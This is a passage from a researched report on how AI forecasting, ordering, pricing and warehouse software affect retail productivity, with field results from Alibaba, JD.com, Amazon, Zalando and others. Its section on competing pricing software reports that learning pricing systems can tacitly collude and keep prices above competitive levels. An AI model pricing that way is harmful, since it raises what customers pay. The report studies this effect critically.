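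Adding a pretrained model to a well-built forecasting system reduces error only slightly. *FAME* (2026) describes a system that picks among several forecasting models for each product. Adding an earlier Chronos model, which the system used for about one series in ten, cut the total error from 23.4% of sales to 23.0% at Walmart and from 16.8% to 16.5% at Favorita.

Training on more years of sales also reduced the error. Iyer and Dabbeeru's averaged forecast for Walmart had an error of 0.690 when trained on one year of sales, 0.658 on two and 0.642 on four. Adding data from other retailers or product categories never lowered either model's error by more than 0.003 and often raised it.

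Averaging the two tuned models' forecasts gave a 6% lower error at Walmart than LightGBM alone. If the error on each product fell by that much, the example shop would earn about 6.5 more on its fresh product, or 2% of the profit, and 0.4 more on its soup. Even these gains aren't certain. The averaged forecast was more accurate overall than LightGBM on eight of the nine data sets, but when Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated orders in which being a unit short cost four times as much as having a unit too many, it led to lower costs on only six.

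### The claim that AI cuts errors by 20% to 50%

Software vendors promise much more. Svitla's *How is AI reshaping inventory forecasting in logistics and transportation?*, for example, says research by the consulting firm McKinsey shows that AI cuts forecast errors by 20% to 50%. McKinsey's *AI-driven operations forecasting in data-light environments*, from February 2022, gives that range, along with a fall of up to 65% in lost sales. Both figures come from a 2017 McKinsey report.

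McKinsey's *Supply Chain 4.0* gave a similar but still older figure in June 2016, putting the reduction in forecast error at "often" 30% to 50% without a source. It bases its other headline figures, for costs, lost sales and inventory, on the firm's "experience from numerous studies and quantitative calculations". McKinsey's *Supply Chain 4.0 in consumer goods* repeats the 30% to 50% and mentions "a few major consumer-goods players" without naming them. Neither article identifies a data set or error measure behind the range. Svitla's version adds an error measure, the mean absolute percentage error. The claim probably began as consultants' experience with clients, and it has since come to look like a research finding.

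The range is still plausible for a retailer that starts from a crude method. The average of Iyer and Dabbeeru's two tuned models had an error 35% to 60% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. But its error ranged from 10% smaller to 2% larger than that of tuned LightGBM, so a retailer that already uses machine learning is unlikely to see a reduction near 20%. In McKinsey's own worked example from 2022, a utility's call centre tried a range of models and improved the accuracy of its call-volume forecasts by almost 10%.

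The 65% fall in lost sales is also possible, but it may be worth very little. If the tinned-soup shop gets the better forecast and still stocks 159 tins, its lost sales fall by 80%, from 0.28 tins a day to 0.05. This adds about 0.9 a day to its margin, on daily sales of roughly 1,000.

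## Ordering stock: field results from Alibaba, JD.com and Amazon

In the fresh-food and tinned-soup examples, a short formula turned a demand forecast into the best order, because the shop ordered every day and the goods came the next morning. Most retailers order less often, wait longer for delivery, and lose customers who find a product sold out. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, call finding the best order under these conditions "notoriously difficult" even when the pattern of demand never changes. Researchers have proved only some properties of the best order, such as that it shrinks as stock grows.

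Alibaba, JD.com and Amazon have trained neural networks to place stock orders and tested them in live operations. Most of the gains they report are reductions in stock rather than increases in sales, and holding less stock saves surprisingly little money.

### Forecasting first or learning the order

The classical method forecasts demand for the whole wait and uses the forecast to set the target in the base-stock rule. *ORPR* gives the version that JD.com's engineers used as a benchmark:

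target = average daily demand × days to cover + safety factor × standard deviation of daily demand × √(days to cover).

The days to cover are the interval between orders plus the delivery time. Suppose a product sells an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 4. If the retailer orders every 7 days and delivery takes 5 days, it has to cover 12 days, when it expects to sell 120 units. A safety factor of 1.645, enough to meet demand 95% of the time, adds 23 units, for a target of 143. With 60 units in the warehouse and 40 on the way, the retailer orders 43.

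The formula assumes that one day's demand is unrelated to the next day's, that deliveries arrive on time and that customers wait for sold-out products. Retailers can correct for each of these, but the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable. The forecast may also be a poor basis for the order, because a model that minimises average error gives the same weight to errors on products that spoil as to errors on products that keep.

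Reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards good results, such as few stockouts and little surplus stock, rather than accurate forecasts. But when an order turns out badly, staff can't easily tell whether the error came from estimating demand or from deciding how much stock to hold against it.

### How DeepStock chooses an order

Since October 2025, Alibaba has used DeepStock to order every product that it sells itself on Tmall, more than 100,000 products across about 20 warehouses. For each product and warehouse, DeepStock uses fixed facts, such as the category, supplier, delivery time and profit margin, and changing ones, such as upcoming promotions, the season and social media trends. It also uses the stock on hand and the orders on the way. Alibaba retrains it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data.

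Training uses two networks. One proposes an order, and the other estimates the eventual loss from it, counting both stockouts and slow turnover. As a simulator replays past demand, the second network corrects its estimates against the results, and the first shifts towards orders with a lower estimated loss. Turnover time is a ratio over a whole season, so it can't be calculated for a single order. Xie and colleagues instead score each order on the number of days between its arrival and the next order's.

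This kind of training works only with the right settings, such as how far to adjust the network after each result. It has at least ten settings, and Alibaba needs about 24 hours to try one combination. With poor settings, the network can make obvious mistakes, such as placing a huge order when the warehouse is already full.

Alibaba's remedy was to build the classical rule into the network's output:

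order = max(learned target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

Even without any training, if the network sets a target of 143, the order falls from 43 to zero as stock rises from 100 to 143. The network therefore starts from sensible behaviour, but it can still learn to override the rule by setting a higher target when stock is high. In simulations, Xie and colleagues found that the rule kept stock within a narrower range, so the same situations came up more often and the second network learned their consequences faster.

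A second rule deals with the difference in scale between a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000. The network sets the target indirectly, by outputting a constant and multipliers for recent sales, longer-term sales, a near forecast and a more distant one. A multiplier of 1.2 on the weekly forecast contributes 12 units for the slow product and 12,000 for the fast one. A single network can therefore order both, whereas Alibaba's earlier system, which the company had compared with human buyers, needed separate models for bestsellers and slow sellers. Under this rule, DeepStock still relies on forecasts and learns how to use them.

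Alibaba compared versions of the network on past data for 5,000 products, after ten trials of each. The company's score counts one percentage point of stockout rate as two days of turnover time. On that score, the version with neither rule was 26 days worse than the version with both, the version with only the subtraction rule was 18.5 days worse, and the version with only the multipliers was 8.4 days worse. The classical subtraction rule made training workable only when combined with the multipliers.

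### Why Alibaba's results range from one day to nine

Alibaba has measured DeepStock's effect in three ways.

| Products | Comparison | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of imported products, July 2024 | The other 90%, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
| All imported products, April 2025 | Simulation of the old system | −1 day | No clear change |
| 87% of domestic products, April 2025 | Simulation of the old system | −2 days | No clear change |
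| All imported products, July–August 2025 | Same months of 2024 | −20% | No noticeable rise |

The results in the first two rows are compatible, because Alibaba picked the pilot products for their poor stock figures. If the other products gained nothing, a gain of 9.53 days on a tenth of the products would add only 0.95 days to the average across all products.

The 20% fall in turnover time for imported products is harder to reconcile with the simulation, which estimates a fall of one day. One day is 20% only if these products had previously spent five days in stock. If they had spent 40, turnover time fell by eight days, and the simulation accounts for one of them. The other seven could come from changes in suppliers, demand or the range of products. But the simulation may also underestimate the full effect, because it covers the month of the rollout, when warehouses still held stock that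 the old system had ordered.

The April averages give every product equal weight, but the effect was much larger for fast sellers than for slow ones. Among domestic products, turnover time fell by 4.0 days for the bestsellers and by 0.6 days for the slowest group. The averages therefore understate the effect on total stock if bestsellers make up much of that stock.

The April simulation is the best of the three estimates for the whole business because it covers nearly all products. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls DeepStock the clearest public case of a learned system running an entire ordering operation, but cautions that the figures come from the company and are unaudited.

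### What less stock is worth

The estimated 350 million yuan (7%) cut in Alibaba's stock frees that money only once. The yearly gain is the 13.3 million yuan saved in capital costs.

This figure leaves out storage, handling, insurance, and losses on goods that go out of date. If those together cost another 10% of the value of stock each year, the saving would be about 48 million yuan. Alibaba would save on storage only if it gave up the empty warehouse space or put it to good use. The figure also leaves out the cost of building, training and maintaining the system, which would reduce the saving.

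Holding less stock leaves gross margin per worker unchanged, as in the earlier example, but raises total factor productivity slightly if stock counts as capital. If stock makes up half of a retailer's capital and capital has a weight of 0.20, a 7% cut in stock reduces capital by 3.5% and raises total factor productivity by about 0.7%.

A tiny loss of sales can cancel the saving from holding less stock. In the example shop from the first section, a 7% cut in stock saves about 1,900 a year at Alibaba's cost of capital, and a 0.06% fall in sales would cost as much. A finding of "no clear change" in the stockout rate therefore doesn't establish that a retailer gained overall. To show that, the retailer would need to measure sales far more precisely than any of these companies report.

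### JD.com's snack trial

JD.com's new ordering model has under a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while Alibaba's networks have up to billions. Training takes less than a day on a single chip. The model first learns from reference orders that planning software calculated with hindsight. In the reinforcement stage, part of its reward is for staying close to those orders. The rest is +1 if the model's order beats the reference order on both turnover and lost sales in a simulation, −1 if it is worse on both, and zero otherwise.

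The live test of September 2025 covered 331 meat snacks, cakes and pastries, and egg snacks, in 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. Managers picked products for which staff rarely overrode the software's orders, so that the test would measure the model's performance rather than the staff's decisions. The results may therefore not apply to products that staff often adjust. JD.com matched each treated product with one in the same category with similar demand and turnover that stayed on the existing system.

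*ORPR* reports that the treated products' turnover time was 5.27 days shorter and their holding cost, the cost of keeping goods in stock, was 29.95% lower. After adjusting for the difference between the groups a year earlier, turnover time was 4.07 days shorter. *ORPR* also reports an 18.35% reduction in holding cost, but this is the difference in percentage points between the treated products' rise of 3.7% over the year and the other group's rise of 22.05%. Those rises imply a reduction of 15%. The figures also imply that the treated products already cost about 18% less to hold in September 2024, when both groups were on the old system, so roughly half of the 30% saving existed before the trial.

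The trial couldn't measure the savings from fewer lost sales, which were expected to be the larger part of the benefit. In JD.com's earlier simulation on 5,319 snack products, the new model reduced total cost by 9.7% compared with the existing system, and nearly three-quarters of that saving came from fewer lost sales rather than less stock. The in-stock rate rose by 0.47% in the trial, but that figure doesn't show how much money the additional sales were worth.

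Reinforcement learning added little in a simulation of a big promotion. The network reduced total cost by 10.0% before the reinforcement stage and 9.9% after it. The reference orders were too cautious for a sudden surge in demand. JD.com then trained the model further on a small set of orders by human experts, and the reduction reached 11.2%.

### Which warehouse should hold the stock

JD.com also has to decide where to keep its goods. Eight large regional warehouses carry the full range, and each supplies 5 to 13 smaller ones closer to customers. A small warehouse can deliver faster, but only if it has every product in the customer's order. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company chooses the products for the small warehouses and how many units to send each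 day.

The old method stocked the products that had appeared in the most orders. At 18 small warehouses over two weeks in May 2024, it would have covered 58.29% of orders. Using machine learning to predict the most frequently ordered products raised the figure to 58.83%, which Shen and colleagues estimate as 100,000 more orders. But stocking popular products doesn't cover an order that also includes something the warehouse lacks. A simple procedure addresses this by dropping the rarest products, deleting every past order that contained them, and recounting how many orders each remaining product appears in. This procedure alone covered 58.56% of orders. Combining its list of products with the machine-learning list covered 60.50%, so most of the gain came from accounting for which products customers buy together rather than from better prediction.

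For the daily shipments, JD.com trained a neural network that forecasts sales, sets stock levels and simulates the result for a whole region. It keeps the sales forecast as a separate output, so staff can check whether a bad decision came from a bad forecast. In tests on past data, the small warehouses met 58.59% of their demand with the network and 57.55% with the better of two older methods. Lost sales across the region rose from 2.81% to 2.86%, because a unit sent to one small warehouse can no longer serve customers elsewhere.

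JD.com now uses both systems across its network in China. Shen and colleagues report that the company saves $6.13 million a year in holding and capital costs at the small warehouses and has saved $22.32 million on transfers between warehouses. They don't say what they compared these figures with, so the savings could include the effects of other changes. If the estimates are roughly right, moving goods less often saves much more than holding less stock. Fewer transfers also save drivers' and warehouse workers' time, which directly raises labour productivity if the company uses that time for other work.

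### Amazon's differentiable simulator

Amazon trains its network without the second network that Alibaba uses to estimate losses. Madeka and colleagues assume that demand, prices and delivery times don't depend on how much Amazon orders, so the simulator can replay them unchanged for any ordering system and recalculate only stock, sales and cash. For weeks when a product was sold out, the simulator estimates demand from visits to the product's page. If 2% of visitors normally buy, 500 visits while the product is out of stock count as 10 missed sales.

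The simulator is "differentiable", so calculus can give the effect of a slightly larger order on total profit. For the fresh product in the earlier example, one more unit would have earned 4 where stock ran out and lost 6 where units were left over. The method adds up these effects over thousands of products and adjusts the network in the direction that raises profit. It needs less tuning than ordinary reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's comparison on its own past data, Amazon's method without built-in rules was only 3 days worse than the full DeepStock, while Alibaba's algorithm without them was 26 days worse.

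Amazon has published a 26-week live test that randomly split 10,000 products between the network and the company's existing ordering system, which is based on a classical formula. Stock was 12% lower with the network, give or take 6 percentage points, and revenue did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Random assignment and half a year of data make this stronger evidence than JD.com's month with hand-picked products, though products that share warehouse space can still affect each other. Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue, which matters because in the example shop a 0.11% fall in sales would cancel the saving from 12% less stock.

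Later results were mixed. The two simulators described earlier use the same approach, but only the network trained on the newer one showed a gain in live trials.

### Does learning beat a well-tuned classical rule?

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning often does no better than a good ordering rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2022 study by Gijsbrechts and colleagues that tested it on standard inventory problems. Reinforcement learning matched strong classical rules on some of them, but only after a lot of tuning, and rules designed for a particular problem often beat it.

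The companies' own simulations partly support the sceptics. Amazon replayed 19 weeks of demand for a sample of 80,000 products and compared each system's profit with the profit possible with perfect foresight.

| Ordering system | Share of the profit from perfect foresight |
|---|---|
| Classical formula | 65% |
| Classical formula adjusted for delivery times | 74% |
| Two standard reinforcement learning methods | 71% each |
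| Random search over network settings | 78% |
| Differentiable simulator | 79% |

Amazon's method earned 21% more than the plain formula but only 7% more than the adjusted formula, which beat both standard reinforcement learning methods. In JD.com's snack simulation, a textbook rule also beat the company's existing system, achieving 72% of the new model's cost saving. The rule was the target formula above, but with a demand distribution that allows for occasional very high sales.

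Maggiar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, reply that earlier studies tested reinforcement learning unrealistically. Many trained a separate network for each product on thousands of simulated futures, and some gave the network the true parameters of demand. A real retailer has only one history per product and must learn across products. When they applied Amazon's method under a retailer's conditions to several classic problems, including perishable goods, slow deliveries and a choice between two suppliers, it matched or beat the established rules with almost no tuning. In a small example with realistic, shifting demand, learning how much to order directly also beat forecasting demand first.

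The reply is more convincing on tuning than on performance. A single method that works on many problems saves a retailer from designing a rule for each, which is valuable even if the orders are no better. But the evidence again comes from simulations by a company that uses the method. The live tests also don't show how much of the gain requires learning, because they compare the new systems with whatever the company was using before. Amazon's live test used a classical formula that the company could probably have improved by adjusting it for delivery times, as it did in the simulation. A retailer could measure the contribution of learning by randomising products among three systems: the existing one, a carefully tuned classical rule and the network.

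## Pricing: when higher revenue is a productivity gain

A retailer can cut the price of coats when it has ordered too many and raise it when it has ordered too few. Pricing software does both, and either change can bring in more revenue with the same staff. If a price cut sells coats that would otherwise have gone unsold, more goods reach customers for the same work. A price rise mostly moves money from customers to the retailer, but the extra revenue still counts as higher productivity in the usual measures.

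### From a demand estimate to a price

A pricing system estimates how many units a product would sell at each possible price, then picks the price with the best expected result. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Zalando uses for sales campaigns. For each day and country, a LightGBM model forecasts an article's sales at a range of discounts, using data such as the last ten days' sales, stock and page views. The system caps the forecast at the stock available and subtracts expected returns, tax and delivery costs. It then adds a value for each unit left over, based on the profit the article should earn in later weeks.

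How deep the discount should be depends largely on what leftover stock is worth. Suppose a shop has ten jackets with a list price of 100. It has already paid for them, and each one sold costs 5 to ship.

| Discount | Jackets sold | Earned now | Total if a leftover is worth 60 | Total if worth 40 | Total if worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 285 | **705** | 565 | 425 |
| 20% | 5 | 375 | 675 | **575** | 475 |
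| 40% | 9 | 495 | 555 | 535 | **515** |

The shop should keep the full price early in the season, when a leftover jacket might still earn 60, and take 40% off by the end, when it might earn 20. Zalando's managers can also give extra weight to revenue during the campaign, which leads to deeper discounts and lower long-term profit.

Business rules further limit the choice of prices. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (2011) describes how Caro and Gallien helped the clothing chain Zara replace its manual process for pricing clearance sales with software. Zara's shops could display only a few price points for each type of garment, and staff had to find every item and stick a new price on its tag. The software therefore priced whole groups of garments together and could never raise a price during the sale.

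The demand estimate is the weakest part of these systems, because retailers rarely change prices at random. If a grocer discounts ice cream every summer, an estimate from its sales records can attribute sales to the discount that the weather caused. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, measured this error at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks, 82 shops charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products, while 34 other shops priced as usual. In the experiment, a 1% price rise reduced units sold by 0.34% on average. Estimates from ordinary price changes showed a fall of about 2%. Controlling for promotions or allowing three months for customers to respond didn't eliminate the difference. A system trained on the ordinary records would predict that a 10% discount sells about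 20% more units, whereas the experiment suggests about 3%.

A pricing system's own forecast of its benefits is also poor evidence. In a simulation by Birr and colleagues, one version of the system forecast that it would earn 15% more profit during the sale than a system given the exact demand, but it earned 7% less. This may be partly because a system that searches for the most profitable price tends to choose prices at which its forecast is too high.

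### A price rise and a markdown in the example shop

Suppose pricing software raises all the example shop's prices by 2% and customers buy as much as before. Alternatively, suppose the shop normally throws away stock that cost 140,000 and would have sold for 200,000 at full price. The 140,000 is included in its cost of goods. Suppose that markdown software then lets the shop sell all of this stock at half price.

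| | Before | Prices up 2% | Leftovers sold at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Sales | 10.00m | 10.20m | 10.10m |
| Cost of goods | 7.00m | 7.00m | 7.00m |
| Gross margin | 3.00m | 3.20m | 3.10m |
| Gross margin per worker | 75,000 | 80,000 | 77,500 |

The price rise increases margin per worker by 6.7% even though customers buy no more goods, while the markdowns increase it by only 3.3% even though customers buy 2% more. The ranking reverses when both years' sales are valued at the old prices, with the price rise adding nothing and the markdowns adding 6.7%. That last figure overstates the gain from the markdowns, because it counts a leftover summer dress as if it had sold at full price in June.

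A price rise usually reduces sales, but margin per worker can still go up. If unit sales fall by 0.34% for each 1% increase in price, as in the grocery experiment, a shop that raises its prices by 2% sells 0.7% fewer units and its margin per worker rises by 5.9%. If unit sales fall by 2% for each 1% increase, the shop sells 4% fewer units, but its margin per worker still rises by 2.4%. However, the grocery experiment changed the prices of individual products, and a shop that raised all its prices would probably lose more customers.

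The markdown gain is also smaller if bargains replace other purchases. If half the people who buy the leftovers would otherwise have paid full price for something else, and the shop can't sell those other goods later, the gain disappears.

### Markdowns at Zara and Zalando

Zara tested its clearance software from January to March 2009. In Belgium, the software suggested prices for 12 groups of women's clothes, mostly the more expensive and classic ones, while managers priced the other eight by hand. In Ireland, the two sets were swapped. Caro and Gallien measured clearance income as a share of what the stock would have earned at regular prices. They compared the gap between the two sets in each country with the gap in the rest of Western Europe, where managers priced everything. By this comparison, the share rose by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland, which they translate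 into about 6% more clearance revenue.

The software achieved these results by cutting prices sooner on the more expensive clothes in Belgium and keeping prices higher on the cheaper clothes in Ireland. Belgian shops sold 85% of the more expensive clothes, compared with 82% in Ireland, while Irish shops sold 80% of the cheaper clothes, compared with 90% in Belgium. The Belgian result therefore resembles the example shop's markdowns, and the Irish result resembles its price rise.

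The Irish result is also less reliable. The same calculation for 2007, before the software existed, shows an advantage of 2.3 points for Ireland, nearly as large as the apparent effect, and a disadvantage of 1.7 points for Belgium. Caro and Gallien consider these earlier figures unimportant, partly because the Irish one isn't statistically significant. But if the 2007 gaps are close to what would have occurred without the software, the Irish gain almost disappears and the Belgian gain grows. The test is then better evidence for selling more clothes through early markdowns than for delaying markdowns to get higher prices.

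Zalando's evidence is more recent and much larger. In 2023 and 2024, the company ran 23 tests in 12 countries, each lasting 4 to 10 days. It randomly assigned clusters of similar articles to the new system or the old process, in which managers adjusted the discounts from an earlier algorithm.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Profit contribution | +6.0% | +0.8% to +11.0% |
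| Net revenue | +2.2% | −0.8% to +5.3% |
| Sales after returns | +0.6% | −3.1% to +4.3% |

If sales after returns count items, the averages imply that customers paid about 1.7% more per item and kept almost the same number. Most of the measured gain would then come from higher prices or a more expensive mix of clothes. The intervals are wide enough that volume may also have risen. In Germany both sales and profit rose by 16.7%, but with 23 tests, a few results far above the average are likely by chance.

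Interference may also inflate the profit figure, since grouping similar articles probably didn't remove all of it in Roemheld and Rao's earlier tests at Zalando. A week-long test also can't measure what happens to unsold clothes later, even though their future value is central to how the system sets prices.

The time savings are easier to classify because they can raise labour productivity whatever happens to prices. The new system calculates prices in minutes instead of hours, and managers spend less time working out discounts.

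### Raising prices on scarce stock

Rue La La, an American website that sells discounted designer clothes in sales that last a few days, increased its revenue by charging higher prices. Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi, in *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, built a tool for the company that predicts demand for clothes it has never sold before. Unlike Zalando's system, the tool accounts for competition between products by including each style's price relative to the prices of similar styles in the same sale.

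The company let the tool recommend only price increases. From January to May 2014, it accepted the recommendations for about half of some 6,000 styles and kept the old prices for the rest. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that revenue rose by 9.7%, with a 90% interval of 2.3% to 17.8%. They chose the groups by hand to make them similar, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the result. For the cheapest styles, the higher prices reduced the share of stock sold and probably the revenue too. For the more expensive styles, the share sold did not fall significantly.

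Limited stock helps explain why sales held up. Suppose Rue La La has one dress in a given size, and ten people would buy it at $100 but only two at $110. The dress sells at either price. The extra $10 raises margin per worker without increasing output, although the higher price may change who gets the dress.

### Electronic shelf labels

Online shops can change a price at almost no cost, while a shop with paper labels has to pay someone to replace them by hand. Electronic shelf labels let staff change prices from an app. In June 2024, Walmart announced plans to install them in 2,300 shops by 2026, according to Stamatopoulos's *Digital Shelf Labels*.

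Stamatopoulos, Bassamboo and Moreno (2021), in *The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance*, studied an international grocer that adopted electronic shelf labels in 2015. Prices then changed more often and by smaller amounts, mostly downward. Gross margin rose substantially, by much more than the grocer saved on the labour of changing labels. The grocer sold more units at a lower average price, so the gain, unlike the Rue La La result, can't have come from charging more. Most of it came from products with a short shelf life, as we would expect if the grocer was selling food that it would otherwise have thrown away.

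American politicians have worried that shops would use electronic shelf labels to raise prices when demand is high, such as for ice cream on a hot day. A 2025 study by Sanders, Stamatopoulos and Bray looked for such surges in 180 million price observations from 114 shops in one chain that began installing the labels in October 2022. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* reports that temporary unexplained price rises affected 0.005% of products before the labels, and that the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. Base prices mostly followed wholesale costs and competitors' prices, and usually changed across the whole chain at once.

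The study suggests that this chain did not use the labels for surge pricing. It can't show what would happen if a chain combined the labels with software that sets a different price in each shop. A search for short spikes would also miss a slow rise in ordinary prices, like the one researchers found at German petrol stations.

### When competitors use pricing software too

Many retailers set prices partly by watching their rivals, and software lets them respond within minutes. This can weaken competition even if no one agrees to fix prices. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €400 a day. One then cuts its price by 2 cents. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains 4,000 litres of the rival's sales and earns €540 that day. If the rival's software matches the cut at once, each station still sells 5,000 litres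 but earns only €300, so neither has much reason to cut its price.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody had recorded which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures, such as the number of daily price changes and the speed of response to rivals, shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

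Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, because a brand's head office can help its stations pay for new technology. According to a summary by two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had adopted, or at stations without local competitors. If the software's main benefit were better demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too.

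A station's physical output is easy to count in litres. If an adopter sells as much petrol as before at a 15% higher margin, its gross margin per worker rises by 15% but its litres per worker stay the same.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad's 2020 working paper estimated the rise at 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, while the January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated 9% and 38%. The instrument also fails if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time. As a check, the 2021 draft used local broadband quality as the instrument instead and found similar but somewhat larger effects. It also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area had adopted, which would fit software slowly learning that price cuts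 are unprofitable.

Later simulations support the mechanism, but the evidence on businesses run by people is less clear. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) repeated a well-known simulation from 2020 and confirmed that reinforcement learning systems can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence of higher prices when people could choose whether to use an algorithm. Participants often overrode it to undercut their rivals, which discouraged others from adopting it. But businesses would be keener to adopt software they believed would raise profits, so the experiment may understate the risk.

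Rivals are also unusually easy to follow in the German petrol market, because stations must report every price change immediately and all sell nearly the same product. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) points out that online sellers may not know whether a rival's new price is an experiment or a lasting change, or which rivals matter most. The German margins therefore indicate a risk for other retailers, but they are not a basis for predicting margins elsewhere.

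### Separating better prices from higher ones

Flexible prices can still make retail more productive. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that competition authorities generally accept that automated pricing can improve efficiency by responding faster to market conditions. A lower price clears surplus stock, and a higher one can keep a scarce product available for people who want it more, or who have more money. Stamatopoulos also cites research on Chinese data that found electronic labels reduced last-minute orders, overtime and express shipping. Those savings would count as productivity gains at the supplier or warehouse even if the shop's sales stayed the same.

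To separate these benefits from the effect of charging more, a retailer needs the price and quantity of each product, rather than total revenue. For a product with a constant unit cost,

change in gross margin = price change × old quantity + quantity change × (new price − unit cost).

In the example shop, the 2% price rise adds 200,000 through the price term and nothing through the quantity term. The markdowns add 100,000 through the quantity term, where the unit cost is zero because the shop has already paid for the leftover stock.

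The retailer also needs records of stockouts, unsold goods and hours worked. If average prices rise and units stay the same, but fewer customers find the product sold out, customers may be paying part of the higher margin for better availability. Random price changes can help estimate how much customers value availability by showing how many would still buy at each price. Data on repeat visits would show whether higher prices drive customers away after the test ends.

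A company can't measure the effect on competition by testing the software only on its own products. In the small German markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted the software, so a trial at a single station would probably have found no effect. Researchers would need to track prices and quantities from all competitors in many local markets for more than a year, ideally with the software going first to randomly chosen markets.

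## Warehouses, routes and deliveries

Physical productivity is much easier to measure in warehouses and vans than in a shop, because a company can count the parcels. Revenue is a less direct measure, since a pricing system can raise it without the retailer moving more goods. However, a gain in one warehouse or delivery task may not benefit customers or improve the company's financial results.

### From the shelf to the door

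| Step | What the system decides | What it replaces | How to count a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing goods | Which building and shelf hold each product | Popularity lists, fixed layouts | Orders filled from one building; distance walked per pick |
| Assigning picking | Who fetches which products | A supervisor handing out lists | Picks per hour |
| Moving robots | Which robot goes where, and by which path | Walking with a cart; fixed traffic rules | Shelves delivered per robot-hour |
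| Loading | Which van and which spot inside it | Loaders' memory | Parcels loaded per hour |
| Routing | The order of stops | A fixed route and the driver's judgement | Distance per parcel |
| The last stretch | Where the driver or courier should go next | Experience | Parcels per driver-hour |

The benefit of stocking goods in the right places comes mostly in later steps, such as transfers and delivery. Amazon uses AI to predict where products will sell and stocks them in warehouses nearby, which shortens the final drive. Most of the savings from JD.com's planning systems were likewise in the cost of transfers between warehouses.

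### When faster picking delivers nothing

Suppose a warehouse has 40 pickers who each pick 25 parcels an hour, 15 loaders who each load 50, and 30 drivers who each deliver 30. Loading is the slowest stage, so it limits the whole operation to 750 parcels an hour.

| Parcels per hour | Picking | Loading | Delivery | Reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 750 | 900 | 750 |
| Picking 20% faster | 1,200 | 750 | 900 | 750 |
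| Loading 20% faster | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Loading 40% faster | 1,000 | 1,050 | 900 | 900 |

Faster picking doesn't raise output here because parcels pile up in front of the loaders. Faster loading raises output by 20%, but any further improvement has no effect because the drivers become the bottleneck. Moving three pickers to loading would also raise output to 900, with or without new software.

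Faster picking can still save labour if managers schedule fewer pickers. To send out 750 parcels an hour, the warehouse needs 30 pickers at the old speed and 25 at the new one. Including 15 loaders and 25 drivers, total staff falls from 70 to 65, and output per worker rises by 7.7%. A trial that measures only picks per hour would show the same 20% gain if managers kept all 30 pickers and output per worker did not rise.

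### Handing out the picking lists

Software could raise picks per hour by giving workers lists that need less walking. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse that removed this advantage by using the same rule for all workers' lists. For 15 days, a randomly chosen half of the workers got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, while the other half got theirs from a person. Workers who used the machine rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked 16% to 18% more efficiently.

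The gain therefore came from how workers felt about getting their lists from a machine, rather than from better lists. It lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. But the first experiment had only 50 workers (Olin Business School, 2021). Those who still got lists from a person may have slowed down if they saw colleagues using a machine that seemed fairer. If so, a warehouse that switched everyone to the machine would gain less than 16%.

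The result also complicates other tests of assignment software. A company that replaces a supervisor with a better algorithm measures the combined effect of the lists and perceived fairness. To isolate the effect of the lists, it could deliver both the supervisor's and the algorithm's lists through the same machine.

Removing managers' judgement can also do harm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested having an algorithm rather than a manager draw up analysts' case lists at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers probably knew which cases suited which analysts. That knowledge is likely to matter less in a warehouse, where picking lists are much alike.

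### Guiding shoppers to the right shelf

The American grocery delivery company Instacart uses workers called shoppers to pick customers' orders in ordinary supermarkets. It tested an app feature that shows shoppers where products are and which way to walk. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that the randomised experiment covered nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 shops. Those with the guidance picked 3.29% faster and had a 3.83% lower refund rate.

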